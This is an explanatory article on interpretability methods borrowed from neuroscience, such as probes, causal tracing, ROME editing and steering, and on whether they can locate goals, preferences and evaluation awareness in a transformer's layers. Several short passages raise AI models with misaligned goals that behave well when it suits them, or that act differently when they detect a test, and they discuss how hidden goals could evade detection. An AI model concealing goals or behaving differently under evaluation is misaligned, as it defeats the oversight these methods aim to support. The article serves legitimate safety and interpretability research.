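# Locating goals and values in the layers of neural networks with methods from neuroscience

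## Layers, goals and four ways of looking for information

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It takes in a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through a stack of layers and produces a probability for every token that could come next. Most chatbots in wide use today are built on a design called the transformer. Engineers choose the design and the training procedure, but training determines what each layer does, and researchers have to work that out afterwards. This work is called interpretability.

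Some of the best-known results in interpretability research concern facts. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) describes a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Certain activations in a middle layer (numbers the network computes on the way to its output) matter unusually much for that answer. The evidence comes from causal tracing, in which researchers corrupt the input, restore one activation to its value from the clean run, and measure how far the probability of the right answer recovers. If researchers can tie facts to a range of layers, can they do the same for a model's goals, its preferences, or its information about whether someone is testing it?

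Evidence on that question is often a depth profile, a curve that shows how strongly some measure detects a given piece of information or effect at each layer of a network. Several of these measures come from neuroscience, where researchers have long asked the same question about brain regions. *Multilevel Interpretability Of Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) describes one turning point, when pattern analysis of brain scans let researchers move from studying where activity rises or falls to studying what information it contains.

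### Inside a transformer

At each token's position in the sequence, the model keeps a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this vector and adds to it. Chalmers puts its length at over 10,000 for Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024. At the first layer, the vector encodes little more than the token and its position. After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into its prediction of the next token.

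Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron) block, which works on one position at a time. The attention block has several heads working in parallel, each of which computes a query, a key and a value vector at every position. The more closely a position's query matches an earlier position's key, the more of the earlier position's value vector the head adds to the later position. ("Value" here is a technical term unrelated to preference.) The MLP block expands the vector at each position to a larger size, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a rough division of labour in which attention routes and combines information while MLP blocks transform it and often retrieve factual knowledge.

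Both blocks write by addition. With h(l) for the residual stream after layer l, the update is

h(l+1) = h(l) + attention + MLP

where the attention block takes h(l) as its input and the MLP block takes h(l) with the attention output already added. (The formula leaves out some rescaling steps.) Applying it from the bottom up shows that the stream at any layer equals the original token vector plus the sum of everything the blocks below have written.

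Whatever layer 5 writes to the residual stream is still there at layer 30 unless a block in between cancels it, even if no block ever uses it. A strong reading at layer 30 of a depth profile therefore doesn't show that layer 30 computed anything. A location in a transformer also has two coordinates, layer and position, so the same layer can contain a goal at one token but not at another. If a prompt states a goal in its opening sentence, the goal enters the stream at those early positions, and the last position can contain it only after an attention head has copied it there.

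### Four methods and one toy question

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B a text drawing of a grid with walls and a goal square, and had it move towards the square one step at a time. Suppose a researcher has run the model on thousands of such grids, saved the activations of one layer, and wants to know whether they contain information about the goal.

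"Carry" could mean that the information is present, so that someone could work out the goal's location from the activations alone. A stronger meaning is that the activations arrange the information in a particular format, such as one where a single weighted sum of the activations is enough to recover it. The strongest meaning is that later layers depend on the information when the model picks its next move.

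Philosophers tend to say that a layer represents a property only if the layer carries information about the property and the network uses that information. Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, requires both and adds that the layer must be able to get the property wrong. In the grid, this would happen if the activations indicated the top left corner when the goal was at the bottom right, and the model then headed for the top left. Harding treats the layers below the chosen one as an encoder and the layers above it as a decoder. This split is convenient, but Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, point out two limits to it in the brain that apply equally to neural networks. The boundary depends on which site the researcher picks, and some information may travel from input to output without passing through that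 site.

The most common method is decoding with a probe, a small classifier or regression trained to predict a label from a network's activations. For the grid, the label might be the column of the goal square. A linear probe estimates it as Wh + b, where h is the activation vector, and the researcher fits W and b on some grids and checks them on others. The choice of test cases matters. Kriegeskorte and Douglas note that a decoder that learns to tell one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog will succeed even on activity from the retina, because any two images differ there; only success on new cats and dogs suggests that a region separates the categories.

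If a probe works on new grids, the information is present. If the probe is linear, the information is also in a format that a single downstream neuron could read, since a neuron can compute a weighted sum. But a successful probe does not show that the model uses the information. Barez and colleagues warn that it may be left over from earlier processing and not used by any later layer. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent either, because the probe may be too simple for the format. This is a practical concern for the grid task, where Arghal and colleagues found that the model encodes its rough map of the grid nonlinearly.

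An encoding model works in the opposite direction from a probe. It is a regression that predicts activity from features of the stimulus or task, or from another network's activations. The researcher would describe each grid by the position of the goal, the position of the agent and the density of walls, then predict every number in the layer's activation vector from that description. If including the goal's position improves predictions for new grids, the layer's activity depends on the goal or on something correlated with it. Like a probe, an encoding model tests whether information about the goal is present, not whether the network uses it. But it also estimates how much of the activity the goal explains, whereas a probe can extract a faint goal signal from a great deal of unrelated activity. Kriegeskorte and Douglas argue that a single encoding model that predicts better than chance means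 little until researchers have compared it with rival models.

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) measures how far apart a layer's activations are for every pair of grids and records the distances in a dissimilarity matrix. A second matrix expresses the hypothesis by treating pairs of grids with the same goal square as alike and all other pairs as different. Agreement between the two matrices suggests that the goal shapes the layer's geometry. Because the rows and columns of each matrix are stimuli, the method can also compare systems that have no parts in common, such as a layer and a brain region that responded to the same sentences. However, RSA does not identify which units carry the information. *Peeling the Onion of Brain Representations* (Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen, 2019) explains that the geometry stays the same if the whole set of activity patterns rotates. RSA mostly tests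 format, meaning which distinctions are large in a layer. It detects presence only when differences in the goal are big enough to show up in the overall distances, and it too does not show whether the network uses the information.

To test use, someone has to change the activations and see what happens. Kriegeskorte and Diedrichsen make the same demand of claims about the brain. In activation patching, a researcher copies activations from one run of a model into another. If activations from a run with the goal on the left, inserted into a run with the goal on the right, make the model walk left, then they contained information about the goal that later layers use. Causal tracing is one form of patching. Ablation takes information away, for instance by removing the component of h that lies along a probe's direction w:

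h′ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

Steering adds a chosen vector v to the activations during a run, at a strength α, to see whether behaviour shifts:

h′ = h + αv

The vector is often the difference between the average activations in two conditions, or simply the weights of a linear probe.

Interventions can also mislead. If the model still finds the goal after an ablation, it may have been using the layer's information before and now be using a copy stored elsewhere. In steering, the added vector can produce the intended behaviour through a pathway that the model does not ordinarily use, so Barez and colleagues accept successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not as an explanation of the mechanism. The more convincing studies combine methods. Chalmers gives the example of a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers used probes to read the state of the board from the network's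 activations. They then altered the activations so that a black tile would read as white, and the network's moves changed to suit a white tile.

### Goals, preferences and the meanings of "value"

In the toy question, a probe's success at finding the column of the goal square does not show that the model has a goal of reaching that square. The column is a fact about the drawing, and a model asked only to describe the grid would need the same fact without having a goal of going anywhere.

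Chalmers distinguishes beliefs from goals as different attitudes that a system can take to the same content. An AI system might believe that an earthquake has happened or have an earthquake as its goal, so detecting that it represents an earthquake does not show which attitude it has. He thinks causal tracing and probing, as they stand, apply to belief-like states, and that probes are hard to extend to goals without independent information about what the goals are. With facts, researchers can label the data because they know the right answers in advance.

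The shortage of labels is more serious for goals instilled by training than for goals stated in the prompt. Prompted goals are the easiest to study because the researcher wrote them and can change them at will. A trained goal or preference has no such text, and it is dormant most of the time. Philosophers distinguish dispositional attitudes, which a person has even when asleep, from occurrent ones, which are active now. Chalmers places dispositional attitudes in a network's weights and occurrent ones in its activations. All four methods work on activations, so they can detect a trained goal only in runs where something has made it active.

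Behaviour is the usual but imperfect substitute for labels. An agent may fail to reach a goal because it lacks the ability, and, as Arghal and colleagues point out, a system with misaligned goals may behave well whenever good behaviour serves those goals. In one version of their grid, they included a key that opened nothing. The model picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of the moves that departed from the best route went towards it, although the task rewarded neither. Training may have left the model with some pull towards keys, or the model may have misjudged what the key was for, and we can't tell which from its moves alone.

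A preference is a ranking of options, whereas a goal is an outcome that behaviour is directed towards. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured preferences by showing models two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000 and having them choose which one to carry out. They used the choices to calculate a utility for each task, which is the number that best accounts for how often the model picked it over others. These utilities can serve as labels for a probe.

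Utilities of this kind are closely related to what neuroscientists call subjective value, which is how much an option is worth to the chooser, as inferred from choices. But "value" has other senses, and a layer that represents value in one sense might well not represent it in the others. A moral value, for example, is a standard such as honesty or fairness. The distinction between content and attitude applies here too, since a model can contain the information that an act is dishonest without that information affecting what it does.

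State value is a concept from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. It is the total reward the agent can expect from its current state onward, usually with later rewards counting for less. Suppose reaching the goal square earns a reward of 1, and each further step of delay multiplies that reward by 0.9. For an agent on the shortest path, the square next to the goal then has a state value of 1, and a square three steps away has a value of 0.81. In this grid, state value depends only on distance to the goal, so a probe that predicts it perfectly may have detected only distance.

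Situational awareness is a model's information about what it is and what circumstances it is in, such as training, testing or deployment. Evaluation awareness is the part that distinguishes being tested from being used. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) covers probes for this distinction and steering along the probes' directions to see whether models then mention more often that they are being tested. Among the targets other than facts, this one looks the most like a fact, because the researcher knows which prompts come from tests. But that label describes the prompt and doesn't establish whether the model has registered the difference.

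Gilg and colleagues distinguish between descriptive and evaluative representations, and these targets include both. A system might represent an ice cream as cold, which describes the ice cream, or as good, which evaluates how favourable it is to the system in its present context. Distance to a goal square and the fact that a prompt comes from a test are descriptive, while subjective value is evaluative by definition. Harmfulness is harder to separate from value, because a model trained to refuse harmful requests will tend to rank them low, so a probe trained on the model's preferences could score well by detecting only harm.

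Researchers can separate evaluation from description by holding the description fixed and changing the evaluation. Gilg and colleagues count a direction in a model's activations as evaluative if it predicts what the model prefers across tasks and contexts, if its response to a given task changes when the model's evaluation of that task changes, and if steering along it alters the model's choices. They also fit a comparison probe to a separate text encoder, a network that turns text into vectors summarising its content, to measure how well content alone predicts those preferences. *Negative Before Positive* (2026) takes a related approach to valence, the positive or negative character of a text. Its "flip test" pairs good-news prompts with negative counterparts and counts how often the model's score changes sign within a pair. The sign should change in about half the pairs if the model recognises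 only the topic, and in far more if it tracks valence.

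## Tracing facts to layers, and whether the method extends to goals

The search for goals in particular layers follows an earlier search for facts. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) traced factual recall to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. They then rewrote single facts by changing the weights of one of those layers. Later studies mostly found the same region in other models, but also found that tracing a fact is a poor way to predict where editing it will work.

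### Three runs of one prompt

Causal tracing starts from a prompt that names a subject and that the model completes correctly. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) uses "The Space Needle is in the city of". In the clean run, the model reads the unaltered prompt and gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923, while the researcher saves the activations at every token and layer.

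In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors that enter the network for "The Space Needle" and leaves the vectors for the other words unchanged. Meng and colleagues set the standard deviation of the noise at three times that of the model's token vectors. The prompt still calls for a city, but the noise removes most of the information about which landmark it concerns, and the probability of "Seattle" drops to 0.001.

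A third run uses the same noised prompt, except that at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the activation with its saved clean value. The layers above then compute as usual. The result is

tracing effect = P(Seattle | noised subject, one activation restored) − P(Seattle | noised subject)

Suppose that restoring the last token of "Needle" at some layer brings the probability back up to 0.462. (This number is invented; the other two are real.) The tracing effect is then 0.461, half of the 0.922 drop caused by the noise. Hase and colleagues report the effect as a fraction of that drop, so 0 means no recovery and 1 means full recovery. The researcher repeats the third run for every combination of token and layer, which takes 252 runs for this nine-token prompt in a 28-layer model. Keeping only the largest effect at each layer gives a depth profile.

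Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues found that noise on the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, brought back 8.7 of those points. Restoring the last token of the prompt in the top layers also had a strong effect, which is unsurprising because the model computes its prediction from that vector. The peak at the subject was a new finding, and it suggests that the model retrieves something about the Space Needle well before it outputs the city's name.

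A restored residual stream contains everything that lower layers have written to it, so this peak does not show which blocks retrieved the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored the outputs of MLP blocks and attention blocks separately. At the last subject token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with only 1.6 for attention outputs. A single block adds little to the stream, so researchers usually restore these outputs in five or ten neighbouring layers at once. This blurs the depth profile, because with a window of ten, the value plotted at layer 15 reflects roughly layers 10 to 20.

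Meng and colleagues also restored the residual stream at one token and layer while freezing that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring a low layer now had little effect, because the MLP blocks above it could no longer respond to the clean vector. Restoring a higher layer worked about as well as before, so the MLP blocks in between must be essential to processing the subject. Freezing the attention blocks instead did not produce this difference between low and higher layers.

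From this they proposed that MLP blocks in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and add the subject's properties to the residual stream, and that attention in higher layers then copies what is needed to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLP layers could store a given fact equally well.

### Rewriting a fact in one layer

Meng and colleagues tested this mechanism by writing new facts into a single MLP block. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the block's second weight matrix W as a lookup table. An input vector k, called the key, represents the subject, and the output Wk contains what the block retrieves about it. These keys are unrelated to the keys in attention. To change the Space Needle's location to Paris, ROME computes a key for the Space Needle and an output that leads the model to predict "Paris", then changes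 W so that the key produces that output.

To get the key, they feed the model 50 short random texts that each end in "Space Needle" and average the activations inside the block at the last token. To get the output, they search for a vector v that makes the model answer "Paris" when the block produces it, with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a". The new matrix is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

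where C summarises the keys that the block receives on ordinary Wikipedia text. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v. For any other key, the output changes in proportion to that key's overlap with C⁻¹k, and including C keeps the overlap small for typical keys. The edit is "rank one" because the added matrix is the product of one column vector and one row vector.

Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one practically every time on the original prompt and 96.4% of the time on paraphrases. On prompts about similar subjects, whose facts should not have changed, it gave the correct answer the higher probability 75.4% of the time, against 78.1% before the edit. Ordinary fine-tuning of one layer also inserted the new facts, but it reduced the score on similar subjects to 40.4%.

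Edits generalised best when made at the subject's last token around layer 18, close to where the traces peaked. Meng and colleagues took this match as evidence that they had found where and how the model stores facts. They noted that an edit works in only one direction, so changing what the model says about the Space Needle does not change what it says about Seattle's iconic landmark. They also noted that they had tested only facts of this form, not spatial, numerical or logical knowledge.

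### Why the trace does not predict where an edit will work

The tracing and editing results matched on average, but two averages can both peak in the middle layers for unrelated reasons. If tracing finds where a model stores a fact, a fact that traces strongly to layer 6 should be easier to edit at layer 6 than a fact that traces to layer 18. Hase and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, using 652 facts that it completes correctly. They scored each edit by how much it raised the probability of the new answer, as a share of the largest possible rise.

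The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, and near zero at most other layers. In a regression, the choice of layer accounted for 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Many facts traced to layers 1–3 or 16–20, although the standard editing methods successfully change facts by editing layers 4–9.

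A ceiling effect could explain part of this. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on harder tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one. Across these combinations, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left 41.5% unexplained, and the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

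Hase and colleagues found the clearest positive relationship in a variant they call Fact Forcing, which leaves the noise on the subject and changes the weights until the model gives the right answer. The task therefore has the same input and aim as the tracing run. With fine-tuning as the editing method, the tracing effect added about 3 percentage points of explained variance, which is small but statistically reliable. They attribute the relationship to the noised input, because the other variants differed mainly in using a clean prompt. Even for Fact Forcing, they advise ignoring the trace and always editing an early-to-middle layer.

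Hase and colleagues conclude that causal tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows which activations carry the information that leads to the answer, whereas a successful edit shows where a change to the weights can override it. Studies that probe and steer goals find a similar mismatch. Because every layer adds to the same stream, a strong enough edit at one layer may outweigh the contributions of five or ten others. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They admit that this is only a hypothesis, and a slightly odd one, since shuffling a transformer's layers badly damages its performance.

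*KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that fits this reading. The software projects the residual stream at each layer onto the vocabulary to show which words the model would favour if it stopped there. When GPT-2 XL completed "Elon Musk was born in", a word associated with South Africa first entered the top ten at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the false answer "Germany" ranked first from layer 24 onwards. It emerged 15 layers earlier than the original answer had, which suggests that the model was not recalling it in the ordinary way.

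Edits are also weak evidence about where a network stores dispositions, which are closer to goals than facts are. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a small model with 1,024 attention heads. An earlier method used probes to select 16 heads and added a fixed vector at each, which made the model's answers more truthful. Adding such vectors at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect, but this comparison did not isolate the choice of heads, because the method derived both the heads and the vectors from the same activations. Wang and Veitch instead optimized the edit for each set of heads. The random heads then often did as well as the selected ones, and about as well as fine-tuning the whole model. When they sampled 24 heads one at a time, five were as effective on their own, and none of the five had a high probe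 accuracy.

### How stable the traced location is

The traced layer can shift when only the wording changes. Benz and colleagues traced "Paris" in GPT-2 XL to layer 16 with the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and to layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Two phrasings about the Space Needle gave layers 18 and 14. These are a few case studies meant to demonstrate a tool, so they don't show how common such shifts are. All five layers lie in the same broad region, which is consistent with the averages from Meng and colleagues but not with the idea that each fact has a single layer.

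The type of block involved may also vary between models. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, ran causal tracing on 17 models. GPT and LLaMA models showed the familiar peak in early MLP layers, but in Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, the larger effects came from early attention layers. Meng's group had found a similar attention peak in GPT-J, but discounted it in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) because freezing attention at its corrupted values barely changed the trace. Choe and colleagues got the same null result from freezing in Qwen but drew the opposite conclusion. They argue that freezing does not suppress attention enough, and they report that blocking its output altogether reveals its contribution. The finding that MLP blocks recall facts therefore depends partly on which follow-up test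 a researcher trusts.

Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, tested models that start from a row of blanks and fill them in over several steps, using information from both sides of each position. Two such models still showed the same early-to-middle MLP peak at the last subject token as two ordinary models of matching size. The diffusion models' peaks were weaker and more spread out, even among facts that both kinds of model recalled with similar confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, one of the ordinary models, Park and Jo found that early attention played a secondary role to the MLP blocks, which tempers the result from Choe and colleagues.

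Park and Jo also measured edit success directly instead of relying on the trace. The best layers to edit only partly overlapped with the traced region. Edits worked about equally well in both kinds of model when the new answer was a single token. With longer answers, edits failed much more often in the diffusion models, because Park and Jo had optimised the edit with every blank empty, but the model then used it with some blanks already filled. Including partly filled answers in the optimisation restored much of the performance.

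In mixture-of-experts models, knowing the correct layer may not be enough to locate a fact. These models replace each MLP block with many smaller networks, called experts, and send each token to only a few of them. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (Lu, Modarressi and colleagues, 2026) traced facts in two such models. In Qwen3-30B, restoring the whole expert block at layer 44 had the strongest effect, and one of its 128 experts accounted for about half of the recovery. In Mixtral, Lu and colleagues selected layer 19, although layer 21 did slightly better on new facts. The single expert they identified at layer 19 helped less than the other active experts did on average, but the pair to which the model had routed the token helped more than other pairs. They restored activations at the end of the prompt rather than at the subject, so their layer numbers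 are not comparable with the peak that Meng and colleagues found.

### What the method presupposes

In these studies, tracing usually locates a fact in a range of layers rather than a single layer. Even this is possible only because facts like the one about the Space Needle have four properties that make them easier to trace.

- The prompt contains a subject, so noise on a few tokens can remove the relevant information and leave the rest intact.
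- The answer is a single word, so one probability measures success.
- The clean and corrupted runs match in everything except the content under study.
- The model's weights supply the answer. The prompt mentions the Space Needle but not Seattle, so recovering "Seattle" says something about stored knowledge.

An instructed goal meets some of these conditions. If a prompt tells an agent to reach the top left corner of a grid, specific words state the goal, and the researcher can add noise to them or swap them for "bottom right" to make a good matched pair. But the prompt supplies the goal's content. Restoring the activations at "top left" puts back what the noise removed, so a peak there shows only that the model's output depends on the instruction. Peaks at later tokens are more informative, since they could show how attention carries the goal to the point where the model chooses a move. Neither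 result would identify an association in the weights that ROME could rewrite.

The method's reliance on a single-word answer is also a problem for studying agents. An agent's first move may be one token, but a goal governs a series of moves, and many agents write out their reasoning before they act. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) traced small transformers, some trained to write out their reasoning and some not. On comparison and sorting tasks, the models without this training showed strong effects concentrated in layers 1 to 7, while the models that reasoned in writing showed no clear causal link between particular prompt tokens and the final answer. On a third task, which required chaining two facts, the reasoning model did show an orderly trace, so written reasoning does not always prevent the method from working.

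*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a related difficulty with an agent in a grid world. Targeted edits to the agent's hidden activations had much less effect than interventions on its written reasoning, even though probes could decode those activations very well. If part of the route from goal to action runs through text the model has already written, restoring one activation at one layer will miss that part.

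A trained-in preference is stored in the weights, as a fact is, and a forced choice between option A and option B gives a one-token answer. But a preference has no equivalent of a fact's subject to corrupt. Adding noise to the description of option A removes the information about what option A is, along with any basis for liking it. If restoring an activation then brings back the original choice, the activation may carry only the description. A proper corrupted run would change only the evaluation, which some studies that patch and steer preferences try to do by changing the context.

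Evaluation awareness is even harder to trace. The signs that a prompt is a test may be spread across its format, scenario and tone, so there is often no short span to corrupt. Matched pairs are scarce because real tests differ from real use in many ways at once. The relevant information is also split between the weights, which hold general knowledge of what tests look like, and the prompt, which contains the particular clues. Researchers can get a one-word answer by asking the model whether it is being tested, but this assumes that the answer depends on the same internal state as the model's behaviour under test.

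That assumption fails for the current year, a simpler piece of situational awareness. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two methods to measure which year a model treats as current. In one, the model continues a phrase such as "In 1960 there", and its choice between "was" and "will" shows whether it treats that year as past. In the other, the researchers ask the model for the year directly. After post-training, the two methods gave similar years, close to the training data cutoff.

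The internal mechanisms differed between the two tasks. In the verb task, van Adrichem and colleagues found a single direction in the residual stream of OLMo2-7B, an open model, that carried the relevant information about the year. Swapping the activation along this direction between two prompts changed the tense of the verb. The swap worked at the last token of the year from layer 4 to layer 22, a pattern much like that for facts. When they asked the model for the year directly, they found no consistent location. They disabled attention and MLP blocks five layers at a time for four wordings of the question, and the influential tokens and layers changed from one wording to the next. The most influential token was often the first in the prompt, even when it had nothing to do with time.

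Attempts to change the year confirmed the split between the year a model states and the tense it uses. van Adrichem and colleagues trained a smaller OLMo2 model on system prompts that said what year it was, then tested it with prompts of the same kind. The model stated the right year for 94.6% of 351 target years, but its use of tense matched the target for only 1.7%. Weight edits aimed at tense changed it but left the stated year at about 2023, while edits that changed the stated year hardly affected tense. Tracing the answer to "Is this a test?" could likewise find the parts of a model that produce the answer but miss whatever makes the model behave differently during a test.

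### Information, use and the problem of attitudes

Chalmers asks which of the two conditions for representation each method relies on: carrying information or being used. The information condition works well for perception, where a neuron in the visual system represents edges because edges make it fire. It works less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. The use condition handles those concepts better but often doesn't settle exactly what is represented.

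While probes rely on information, causal tracing relies almost entirely on use. An activation counts as representing that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris because restoring it makes the model output "Paris". Chalmers limits causal tracing, as it stands, to belief-like states, although a method based on use might seem well suited to goals, since goals are supposed to drive behaviour.

Tracing is harder to extend to goals because it measures a model's output, and actions are harder to interpret than factual statements. When a model completes a factual sentence with "Paris", researchers can reasonably treat the completion as expressing something like a belief. On the principle that Chalmers describes, a system desires an outcome roughly when it acts in ways that would bring the outcome about if its beliefs were true, so an action reflects both a goal and beliefs. Suppose that restoring one activation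 makes an agent in a grid go left instead of right. From that move alone, researchers cannot tell whether the activation carries the goal, the information that a wall blocks the right-hand path, or just the instruction to move left.

Chalmers suggests that researchers might extend the method to goals by tracing sentences that express them, such as "My goal is that ...". These sentences would again give the method a short answer to trace, and they would state explicitly that the attitude is a goal. But the method would then trace what the model reports. The experiments on the current year show that a model's stated answer and the information behind its other behaviour can depend on different mechanisms. A model could likewise have learned to describe its goals without using those descriptions to choose its actions.

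### Adapting the trace

In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) applied tracing to instructions for simple tasks, such as naming a country's capital. They replaced the instruction with uninformative text instead of adding noise to a subject. The replacement text had a similar length and probability, and could be a passage from Wikipedia or an instruction for a different task. They then set the output of one attention head at a time to its average value under the real instruction and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose.

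Using the adapted method, Davidson and colleagues added together the outputs of the 20 most effective heads to get a vector. Inserting it into runs with no instruction raised accuracy from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But when they repeated the procedure with worked examples instead of instructions, most of the top heads changed. The two lists of 20 shared seven heads in the Llama models with 3 billion parameters and four in those with 8 billion. So the location of even one simple task depended on how the researchers communicated it.

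Causal tracing doesn't require the output to be a true statement, so the outcome measure can also change. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) searches for sets of components that matter together, and treats ordinary tracing, which restores one component, as a special case. It applies the same framework to gender bias, where the score indicates whether the components push the model towards a stereotype or away from it.

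To locate a goal in a grid task, a researcher could combine these ideas by patching single activations between two prompts that differ only in the goal square and measuring how the model's preference between moves changes. The researcher would then need to repeat the test on grids with different walls and starting positions. An activation that carries the goal should make the agent head for that goal whichever move this requires, while one that carries only "left" should push the agent left even when the goal is to the right. This control addresses the ambiguity between goals, beliefs and actions, but a model told to describe the best route for someone else might also pass it.

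Swapping goals requires the researcher to name both goals in advance, whereas adding noise to a subject requires no theory of what else the model might have said. A hidden goal that nobody has thought of would therefore not appear in the results. Chalmers makes a similar complaint about tracing facts, which tests one specified proposition at a time and cannot produce a list of unexpected ones. The adaptation also loses the step from activations to weights, because an instructed goal comes from the prompt. For a goal instilled by training, the researcher could compare the model with a version saved before the relevant training, but any difference might come from something else that the training changed.

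## What a curve over layers measures

Researchers can draw a depth profile for any measure that they can repeat at every layer. *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics* (2026) points out that layer studies differ widely in what they plot, which may be the accuracy of a probe, the similarity between two layers or a geometric quantity such as curvature. Two profiles that both peak at layer 15 may therefore have little to do with each other. Even a single probe curve is easy to misread as showing that the model gains information. The model can't gain information between two layers, even if the probe's accuracy climbs from 60% to 90%.

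### Why information cannot rise with depth

Let Y be a property of the prompt, such as the column of the goal square in a grid, and let S(l) be the model's full state after layer l, meaning the residual stream at every token position. The mutual information between them,

I(Y; S) = H(Y) − H(Y | S)

is the number of bits of uncertainty about Y that disappear when someone learns S. Layer l+1 computes its state from S(l) and nothing else, so

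I(Y; S(l+1)) ≤ I(Y; S(l))

This is the data processing inequality, which *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) applied to probes. Processing can lose information about Y but never add any, so no layer can contain more information about Y than the prompt does. Often none is lost. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) notes that the activations of BERT, an early language model from Google, provably contain the same information about any task as the original sentence.

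The argument also applies to a model's preferences. Once training has fixed the weights, the text of a task determines how strongly the model favours it, apart from any randomness in how the model picks its words. The raw tokens therefore already contain all the information about that utility, in the sense that anyone with a copy of the model could compute it from them.

A linear probe's accuracy can rise across layers because the information changes format. Suppose the residual stream encodes g, which is +1 if the goal is in the right half of the grid and −1 if it is in the left half, and a, which is defined the same way for the agent. The product ga is +1 if the two are in the same half and −1 otherwise. No weighted sum of g and a, with any cut-off, gets more than three of the four combinations right. If an MLP block computes ga and adds it to the residual stream along a separate direction,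 a linear probe's accuracy rises to 100%, although g and a already determined the answer.

The curve can also rise because attention copies information to the token the researcher probes. Many studies probe only one position, often the last, and the inequality does not apply to a single position. Accuracy at the last token can go from chance to perfect even though the full state gains no information.

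Some researchers have defined information differently so that processing can increase it. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) uses usable information, roughly what a given family of probes can extract. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* considers what an agent can learn from a limited number of examples, and proves that the data processing inequality fails for this quantity. Both definitions are closer to what a probe curve plots. They also make the curve depend on both the model and the probe, so using a different probe or training it on more examples can change the curve's shape.

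A curve can also fall because information changes format between layers. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models, from BERT to Llama 3.1, for a word's dictionary form ("walk" for "walked") and its grammatical form, such as past tense. Linear probes recovered the dictionary form with 80–100% accuracy in the first layers, but their accuracy fell with depth, from 90% to 30% in one model. Small nonlinear probes scored higher and declined less, so at least part of the drop came from a change of format rather than a loss of information. Accuracy for the grammatical form stayed between 90% and 100% at every layer.

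### One mechanism, three locations

An invented three-layer model shows how much the choice of measurement matters. Each prompt describes a task and ends by asking the model whether it accepts. Layer 1 computes the task's value and stores it at the task's token, as +1 or −1 along one direction. Layer 2 copies that number to the last token. Layer 3 reads only the last token, and the model accepts if the number is positive.

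A researcher trains linear probes for the value at both tokens and tests them on new tasks, half good and half bad. Before layer 1, the vectors identify the task, but a linear probe can't yet predict the value of tasks outside its training set. The researcher also steers the model by adding −3 along the value direction at the task's token. This is done on tasks the model would normally accept, and the researcher counts how often it declines them.

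| Point of measurement | Probe at last token: accuracy | Probe at task token: accuracy | Steering at task token: choices reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before layer 1 | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| After layer 1 | 50% | 100% | 100% |
| After layer 2 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| After layer 3 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

The last-token probe detects the value from layer 2 onward, and the task-token probe detects it from layer 1 onward. Steering works only up to layer 1. It works even before layer 1, where neither probe detects the value, because the added −3 stays in the stream, layer 1 adds +1, and layer 2 copies the sum. This assumes that the value direction doesn't affect how layer 1 computes the task. Once layer 2 has copied the sum, changing the original has no effect, although the task-token probe still scores 100%.

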